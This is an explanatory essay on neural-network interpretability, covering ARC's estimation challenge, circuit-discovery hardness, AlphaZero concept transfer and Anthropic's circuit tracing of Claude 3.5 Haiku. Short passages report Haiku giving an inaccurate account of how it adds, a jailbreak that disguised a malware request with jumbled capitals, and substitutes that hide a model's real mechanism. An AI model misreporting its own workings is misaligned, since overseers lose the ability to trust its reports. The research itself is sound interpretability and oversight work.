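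A mechanistic estimate can be worthless, such as a guess, made without looking at any weights, that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore judges an estimate by whether it comes at least as close to the truth, on average, as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do this if given suitable hints about the network's structure. Sometimes knowing the structure helps enormously. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can multiply the chances to get one in a billion billion, whereas sampling would take about a billion billion trials to catch the alarm once. Such rare events are the reason for the programme, since ARC hopes to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic.

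The second yardstick, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the patterns it points to without giving a reason for them, to the surprise that remains in the result after a reader accepts the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin flip.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin flips. Part of the explanation is the last gate, an OR, which outputs "true" three times out of four if its inputs are random. A closer look shows that the NOT gates in the top and bottom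 halves follow a pattern, and finally that every AND in one half has an OR as its counterpart in the other.

| What one has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third discovery settles the question, because it means that the bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, and either a statement or its opposite is always true. The second discovery was almost useless until the third was made.

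ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. Unlike the short proofs of Gross and colleagues, such an explanation doesn't have to allow for the worst case. It treats the parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a relation, just as people expect a tenth of the digits of pi to be zeros although nobody has proved it. The explanation may therefore need revision if someone finds a new relation.

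### Ten numbers, then thirty-two

The trained version of the two-unit network has ten parameters and gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. After a harmless rescaling, its weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones but different sizes.

To find out why the network errs so rarely, ARC treats each pair of inputs as a point on a plane. Doubling both numbers doubles both scores, so only the point's direction from the origin matters. The plane divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is one fixed multiple of the first number minus another fixed multiple of the second. In four wedges, knowing which multiple is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two contain the points where the numbers are nearly equal, so the multiples there have to match for the network to be always right, and they match to within about one part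 in 2,048. The network errs only in the slivers this mismatch creates, which take up about 1/13,000 of the full circle. Calculating this figure takes a handful of steps, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the rough sizes of four of them, 4 for the easy wedges, and 22 for the two close matches. ARC thinks training plausibly put in about the same number of bits, since it probably had to push those multiples together. Nobody has measured how many bits training put in, so "full understanding" is partly a judgement even here.

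The network with 32 parameters has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through it wedge by wedge would already take too many checks to count as a good explanation. The researchers noticed that parts of the network are approximately mirror images of one another, so one check could replace several. They produced two estimates of its accuracy that perform roughly as well as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than they were about the smaller one. They also learned enough to design a better network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

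### Where the explanation stops

The 432-number network has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions to check grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the researchers gave up on checking them all and looked for units with a recognisable function.

They found two, units 2 and 4, that take almost nothing from the rest of the network. At each step, unit 2 adds up the old activations of both. Unit 4 takes the next number and subtracts both old activations from it. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, the sequence 2, 5, 3 gives:

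```
                  unit 2   unit 4   sum
start                0        0      0
after reading 2      0        2      2
after reading 5      2        3      5
after reading 3      5        0      5
```

The sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds the previous maximum.

Three more units build on these two. Unit 7 holds how far the newest number falls short of the record. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest one, and unit 1 ignores the number before that. This is useful because ignoring a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum that remains is then the second-largest. The researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

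The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot be using the same design throughout. Most of the other eleven units receive strong signals from many units, and the researchers could not match most of the trained units to units in their own version. They had also treated weights that were nearly 1 as exactly 1, and the resulting errors grow as one unit builds on another. They could not deduce that the network is right 95.3% of the time, rather than 80% or 99%.

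ARC has set an open challenge to find an estimate that does as well as sampling for this network, which it would consider a major research breakthrough. Because a single estimate might be right by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and testing a method on many altered copies.

### Attempts since

In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader described units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the units' activations, though closer to 95% for some subsets of the data. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

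Another reader, Martin Keane, switched off units one after another and found that almost every removal badly damaged the network's accuracy. On Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and the angle it has reached determines which position the output weights select. A shift about a quarter of the size separates sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. Keane also set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network then made no mistakes, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers.

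Somebody then asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane took a promising next step, which was to note that once you know which units are active, the cut-off no longer complicates anything and many steps of the network can be combined into one table of multiplications. But every pair of positions has a different table, and the discussion ends without the estimate.

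Nobody appears to have published a solution since. ARC has made progress on a neighbouring problem. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that can estimate the average output of a wide, plain layered network with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. The method passes statistics such as averages and correlations from each layer to the next. ARC has also started a public contest to improve on it. The random networks are untrained, however, so they have no learned mechanism to discover, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder because they reuse the same weights at every step. ARC acknowledges in its 2026 overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

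### Is the search itself too hard?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for a circuit in a plain layered network are computationally hard. It defines a circuit as a subset of the network's units. One version is to find, for a given input, a circuit of at most, say, 20 units that gives the same output on its own as the whole network.

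This problem is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case without the time becoming impractically long as networks grow. A network of 300 units has more subsets of units than the visible universe has atoms. Finding a circuit that agrees with the network on all inputs is harder still. Limiting the network to a few layers doesn't help, nor does accepting a circuit that is only nearly as small as possible. Even finding a small set of units whose removal changes a single output is NP-complete.

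More modest tasks are easy, such as quickly finding the units that respond to one set of pictures but not to another. One can also find a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one unit it needs, though it may also contain any number of useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if doing so changes little, actually finds circuits of this kind. This would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the network on new inputs.

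All of the hardness results concern the worst case. They show that any fast method will fail on some networks, but trained networks may be exceptions, as the glider is in the Game of Life. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, though they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. For circuits that only have to work on one input, they also show how to translate the search into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice.

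The results don't matter for the 432-number network, because its sixteen units have only 65,536 subsets and a laptop could try them all. Keane found that nearly every unit matters, so the smallest circuit that works is probably almost the entire network, and showing someone that circuit would explain nothing. The hard part is saying what the units do together.

### Is the standard too strict?

People understand many devices without being able to deduce how often they fail. You understand a kitchen scale if you know that the weight squeezes a spring and the pointer moves in proportion. The manufacturer finds out how accurate the scale is by sampling, which means putting known weights on it. It would be odd to say that the manufacturer doesn't understand scales because it can't derive the error from the properties of the steel.

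More networks can be explained under a looser standard. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks on 62 tasks and used an automatic method to convert what the networks had learned into Python code. The method succeeded on 32 tasks. A programmer can read the code and see how the task is done without any estimate of the network's accuracy. The method failed on the other 30 tasks, so a strict standard cannot be the only reason networks are hard to explain.

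A numerical estimate is also useful because it shows how much an explanation leaves out, and it is easy to settle on an explanation that merely sounds right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once (2025)* studies very small networks trained to act as logic gates, and counts the circuits that perfectly reproduce a network's behaviour and the interpretations that fit each circuit. The number of possible interpretations of a single circuit grows exponentially with its size. ARC's understanding of five units does not explain why the network fails on 4.7% of sequences, though it can sound like most of an explanation. Someone could trace the scale's errors to friction or a worn spring, but Keane's experiment shows only that the smaller numbers cause the network's failures, not how they do it.

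I think the standard is too strict as a definition of understanding but about right as a test of whether an explanation is complete. It is also too lenient for telling one person how a network works, because ARC says its explanations may be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human". They are meant for an algorithm to read. Someone could win the challenge with a file of numbers that yields 95.3% but doesn't help anyone understand the network.

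The five tests show that the present explanation is uneven. A person can follow every step for one sequence by doing 2,880 multiplications, which takes 48 minutes at one per second, but she would learn only which position won. She could predict that removing almost any unit will do harm, but usually not which sequences will be affected. She could build a network that does the task better, with 22 units, but it would work differently from the one she wanted to explain. The explanation doesn't account for the measured accuracy. It gives a clear description of five of the 16 units and a formula fitted to the activations of one more. For most of the others, it gives a list of connections to nearly everything else.

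The network may be hard to explain partly because it is so small. The hand-built network has enough units to give them separate jobs, but training had to fit everything into 16 units, and nothing in training rewarded keeping the jobs separate. Each unit of a larger network might therefore be easier to describe. But language models can also easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, and ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to explain a few hundred parameters without much trouble.

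## Chess and Go programs

The networks described so far do things that people can already explain, such as adding modulo 113 or finding the second-largest of ten numbers. The difficulty was finding out how the weights do them. But nobody has written down how to play Go at the highest level, and if that skill has no short description, an explanation of a network that has it can hardly be short either.

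AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, also plays chess. Both combine neural networks with a search. Given a position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these numbers to look ahead along promising continuations, then picks the move that still looks best. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

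### Three rules for noughts and crosses

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand how a neural network learns far better than they understand the trained network. The code that defines and trains it fills a few screens, and students can learn how it works. A trained Go network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how it chooses one move over another. They think the difference is that the code is compact, and so far people have needed compactness for any meaningful understanding.

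They compare Go with noughts and crosses. Although 255,168 different games of noughts and crosses are possible, three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. They have to be the right three. Most people would try these: complete a line if you can, otherwise block your opponent's line, and otherwise take the centre, a corner or a side, in that order of preference. Someone who follows them as O can still lose:

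```
X . .      X . O      X . O
. O .      . O .      . O .
. . X      . . X      X . X
```

On the left, O has no line to complete or block and the centre is taken, so O takes a corner. X blocks the diagonal and now threatens two lines at once. O should have taken a side square, so the last rule needs an exception. The game is small enough that someone can check every case.

Rules for playing Go well seem to have endless exceptions. Lillicrap and Kording write that after any small number of rules, the remaining rules still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success. Even counting only plausible games, with perhaps 800 moves and 100 options for each move, there are about 10^1600 of them, so a hint that rules out half barely helps the player.

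Lillicrap and Kording expect broader skills to be even harder to summarise, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. People have to learn these facts, and they know similar ones about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. A system that recognises all those objects has to contain that information. Researchers had shrunk networks that label photographs, but could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand. A system that could label photographs and also play Go should be even harder to summarise.

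A common reply is that a brain may have some equivalent of temperature and pressure, which are enough to predict much of what a gas will do even though nobody can list the state of every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording answer that gas molecules are all alike, can swap places without changing anything, and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each nerve cell may be unique and its connections may reflect experience going back to birth. They accept that a rough summary might predict something useful, such as an eye movement, but deny that a short model could do the brain's work in a complicated world.

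Rough summaries can still be useful. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) discusses devices that move a cursor or a robotic arm according to activity in the brain's motor cortex. For nearly three decades, researchers interpreted this activity with a simple rule in which each cell has a preferred direction of movement. The rule worked well, though it rests on assumptions that researchers now consider false. Newer methods predict movements better, but Chirimuuta thinks they do less to help scientists understand the brain.

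### Where the argument is weak

The number of possible games shows very little about whether a game has a simple winning strategy. In one game, two players start with two piles of a million counters each and take turns removing one or more counters from either pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins. This game can go in far more than 10^1600 ways, yet the second player always wins by copying every move in the other pile. Such a strategy depends on the game having a regularity to exploit, and people can overlook one for a long time.

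The failure of the instruction books therefore doesn't show that Go has no short description. A solution of Connect Four that covers every position takes up 14 terabytes. The website Random Chaos describes a newer solution that lets the first player force a win without looking ahead, using about 150 kilobytes of data, roughly the text of a short book. The smaller solution covers only positions that arise when the first player follows it, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. It also came long after computers had first solved the game. No one has found a similarly small solution for checkers, where perfect play still depends on a computer search and a database of trillions of endgame positions. No procedure can find the shortest program for every possible output, so such questions can't be settled in general.

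The argument from balloons fits photographs much better than Go, because AlphaZero received no facts from outside and everything it learned follows from rules that fit on a page. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this as a paradox. According to classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot create information, so AlphaZero's weights should contain little more than the short program that produced them. Yet they take up megabytes and hold insights about openings, tactics and strategy. The paradox goes away if one measures information for an observer with limited time to calculate, who can get things from the weights that she could never work out from the program. Skill at Go can therefore be compressed into a short program, but this doesn't help anyone, because a person would have to repeat the training to unpack it, much as people had to run the R pentomino to learn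 how it ends.

Compactness also doesn't quite explain why code is understandable. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) point out that people would understand 10,000 lines of code better than a network with 1,000 weights. The network with 432 parameters supports this. They think this is because a programmer can trace how a mistake in one line affects everything else, while nobody can reliably do this for a mistake in a network's design. They conclude that someone can understand a network's code without understanding the network.

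### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording do not claim to have proved that trained networks cannot be understood. Someone may find an intermediate language in which people could write a strong Go network directly, without training it. Until then, they recommend studying how networks learn, and they advise neuroscientists to do the same with brains. Knowing the training procedure lets a person vary it and apply it to new problems. With only the weights, they can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

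The most ambitious current version of this idea is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues. They propose a science called learning mechanics. Nothing about training is hidden, they write, but the network's design, the data, the goal and the rule for adjusting the weights interact in complicated ways. They therefore look for laws about averages and other coarse statistics, much as physicists do for gases. Lillicrap and Kording rejected the gas analogy for the working brain, but this paper uses it to study learning.

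One success concerns the learning rate, which sets how large a correction training makes to the weights at each step. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training is slow. Under the standard settings, the best rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small network is wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how the rate and the initial weights should depend on width, using formulas of the form

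```
learning rate = constant × width^c
```

With the right exponents, the best constant stays nearly the same across widths, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it for a large one. Other laws describe how a network's error falls as its size, data and computing time increase. These laws also contain exponents, but nobody can yet calculate them in advance for realistic cases.

Knowing the recipe helps explain why training works and how well the result will do on average, but not why AlphaZero prefers one bishop move to another. Similarly, a biologist who understood natural selection perfectly would still have to examine the sodium channel to find out how it opens. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and say their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

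The same recipe can also produce different mechanisms, as it did in Wu and colleagues' shuffle networks. It would explain more if large networks tended to develop the same internal representations. Simon and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they do, but also recent work in which the similarity depends heavily on how it is measured. They also agree that a theory of learning needs a theory of the data. For photographs, a complete account of the data would have to include all the facts in the balloon example.

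### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess coaches often teach an idea without describing it, by setting several puzzles on one theme and letting the student pick it up. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether people could learn ideas from AlphaZero that no person had taught it.

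They first had to find the ideas. They assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A direction here is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer, that gives a high weighted sum when the idea is present. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a direction whose weighted sum was higher at every step of the chosen line than in the worse lines, or lower if the idea was to avoid something.

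Suppose three units have activations of 2, 1 and 4 in the chosen line, and 2, 3 and 1 in a worse one. A direction that counts only the third unit separates the two lines, because it gives the chosen line 4 and the worse one 1. The method keeps the total size of the weights as small as possible, which favours directions that use few units.

Many directions found in this way were useless or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's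 games did not consistently reconstruct them better than patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to find the best continuation in puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then they tried four new puzzles for each of the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

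| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they found AlphaZero's solution to 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count. This sacrifice leaves White better, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles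 before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The study is too small to establish much. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply one of at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as separate measurements. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but its cause is unclear. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they doubt that such experienced players need much encouragement to look for surprising ideas. A group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate these causes, but the study made that kind of comparison only for the program that served as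 a student. Each grandmaster also received different concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one person.

Even with these doubts, the result weakens the case for pessimism. Even if a skill is too long to write down, an expert may be able to learn parts of it from a few examples. The same puzzles would teach a beginner very little, because learning from them takes a great deal of prior knowledge.

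### What the network knows and how it computes

The grandmasters could learn to look for a quiet bishop move without knowing how the network's layers turn the arrangement of the pieces into a preference for it, just as a student can learn French from a teacher without learning anything about the teacher's nerve cells. Schut and colleagues could not define the concept precisely, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what two of its example puzzles have in common. A comparison with known concepts linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is suggestive but far from a definition.

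*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be estimated accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although the program was trained without human games. This shows that the activations contain information about those concepts, but not that the network uses it to choose a move.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). It has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers, which are furthest from the decision, encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy drops to 50–65%. The network plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Much of its skill therefore seems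 to depend on familiarity with ordinary chess positions, which is roughly what Lillicrap and Kording would expect of a skill made up of very many specific rules.

### When people can see the whole model

A short explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot of floor area. Another used eight. Some people saw the formula, while others saw only the prices it produced.

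In the experiments that tested this, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted its output. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the formula's price than by adjusting it.

The formula badly overprices a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers on the screen distracted people who saw the formula from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price on their own before seeing the formula, and the difference did not appear. It returned in the fourth, but essentially vanished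 for people who were warned that the apartment was unusual.

The experimenters themselves could see that the formula put too much weight on bathrooms, and they used this to invent apartments that it would get wrong. So the explanation did make the failure predictable, but only to someone looking for one. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and they worked with a single kind of formula. Engineers whose job is to find faults might well do better.

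AlphaZero is much harder to follow than a price formula. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than eleven days to use each of a million weights once, and that would cover only one of the many positions the search evaluates before a move. A grandmaster who has studied the puzzles can predict some effects of changing the board, such as what happens to the queen sacrifice if Black's pawn has not moved, but she cannot predict the effects of changing the weights. She could not write the weights by hand either, though a programmer could train a similar network. The laws of learning may one day predict the program's average strength, but they would not identify the positions it misjudges. If she looked up what a particular part of the network does, she would find directions that represent a few concepts, some illustrated with example positions instead of defined.

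## Single answers traced through a language model

Schut and colleagues found ideas in AlphaZero's activations, but they could not explain how the network gets from a position to a move. In language models, researchers can now trace part of the path from prompt to answer, usually for one answer at a time.

A language model scores every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model adds one high-scoring token to the text and runs again. Like the network that adds modulo 113, it is a transformer, but it has many more layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens' lists of numbers to later ones, and the units add their results to every list. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the scores.

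Suppose the text is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At first, the list for "is" contains nothing about Texas or Austin, so attention has to bring in information from the earlier words. The activations along the way are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a mention of Texas.

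### Building a graph of one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem. A companion paper from the same team at Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's units. It receives the same inputs and is trained to reproduce the units' combined output, with a penalty for using many of its parts at once. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million parts, of which about 235 are active at any one token. The researchers call these parts features because many of them respond to something a person can name. To label a feature, they read the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add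 to the output of that layer and every later one, so the substitute is called a cross-layer transcoder.

The substitute only approximates the original model, so for each prompt the researchers add unexplained corrections, called error nodes, for whatever it gets wrong. They also record how much each token drew from every other token in the attention steps and hold those amounts fixed. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

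They then link the features. With attention fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a constant. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its constant for a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a constant of 1, it contributes 3, so "say Austin" receives 5 from the two. Drawing each contribution as an arrow produces an attribution graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt.

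Nobody can read that many, so a program estimates how much each feature influences the answer along all possible routes, and discards the weakest. The loss depends on how far one goes. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym, where the completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts of the graph comes from features still in it:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
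|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers combine them into one box in the diagram because all that matters for that prompt is that the word starts with D.

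The finished graph describes the rebuilt model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers alter features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". The graph also has arrows directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

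### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it seems to work out roughly how large the sum is and exactly what its last digit is, and to do both at the same time:

```
about 36 + about 60      ->  sum is near 92   \

->  95
ends in 6 + ends in 9    ->  sum ends in 5    /
```

Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying a 1.

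The exact path has an intermediate step, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the network needs this step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If a feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because each makes 5, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. These pairs contain the same four numbers, so the feature's input totals for them add up to the same amount as for the first two pairs. The nine-number network needed more than one unit for much the same reason.

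Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the exact path and left the rough path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. The experiment is better evidence for the division into two paths than for any exact rule about what happens when one fails.

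The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that never mention addition. In one, a list of references, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the mechanism they found by tracing the sum in very different contexts too, but they could not say how it detects that a reference calls for addition.

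They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same rough and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. Haiku's reply describes a valid way to add but not the steps it used, so asking a model how it works is no substitute for examining its computation.

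Ameisen and colleagues regard these paths as broadly consistent with the clock procedure, for which other researchers have found evidence in language models.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because it produces one token at a time, they had expected it to pick a rhyme only at the end of the line.

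The graph for the last word led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that could end the line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these candidate words also influenced the words leading up to the last one. For example, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also insert a word of their choice. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but when they switched on a feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The same change at any other token of the carrot poem had no effect on the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended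 the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. Information about the later word is there before the line begins, and changing it changes how the line is built, which goes beyond the information about later words that any good predictor of text will contain. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The substitute may have no features for the other words, or the model may sometimes improvise. A reader who understands the rabbit couplet perfectly cannot tell which applies to the next poem.

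### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. A trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer.

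Every graph leaves out some of the computation. Haiku's substitute reproduces the units' output with an average error of 21.7%. The substitute for a smaller model with 18 layers had an error of about 11.5%, but when it ran without corrections, its top choice for the next token matched the model's only half the time. The test used tokens that the model had predicted correctly but without great confidence, so the match rate would have been higher on easier text. The missing computation can also be the part most needed to explain an answer. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with jumbled capital letters, Haiku refused, but error nodes made up almost the whole graph for the disguised words, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

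Attention is a larger omission. Because the method holds the attention amounts fixed, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which attention picked out the word that had followed "Aunt" before. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise left out the step that identified the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention through pairs of features and add the result to the graphs.

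Even an accurate substitute may reach its output by different steps than the real model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects, which were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The experiments on single prompts are also rather lenient, because they usually alter several features at once, often by pushing them below zero, and the researchers report results for the layers where the effect was largest.

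*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a substitute can match a network's behaviour while hiding how the network works. In a small logical network whose true mechanism was known, the substitute turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The arrows that lead straight from Dallas to Austin could partly result from this tendency. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, since exchanging Texas for California changed the real model's answer.

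Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs of models whose weights are public. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia.

### Circuits in the model's own neurons

Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons would avoid the trouble the substitute causes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 neurons. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that such circuits would be hopelessly large. Arora and colleagues found that much of the apparent size came from where people had measured and how they had estimated each neuron's importance. They measured each neuron's activation before the layer mixes the activations together, and used a better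 estimate of importance.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement. In "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with "secretaries", not the nearer noun, "cars". About 200 neurons almost completely accounted for the model's preference for the right verb form. The preference survived when they held every other neuron at its average activation, and largely disappeared when they held those 200 at their averages instead.

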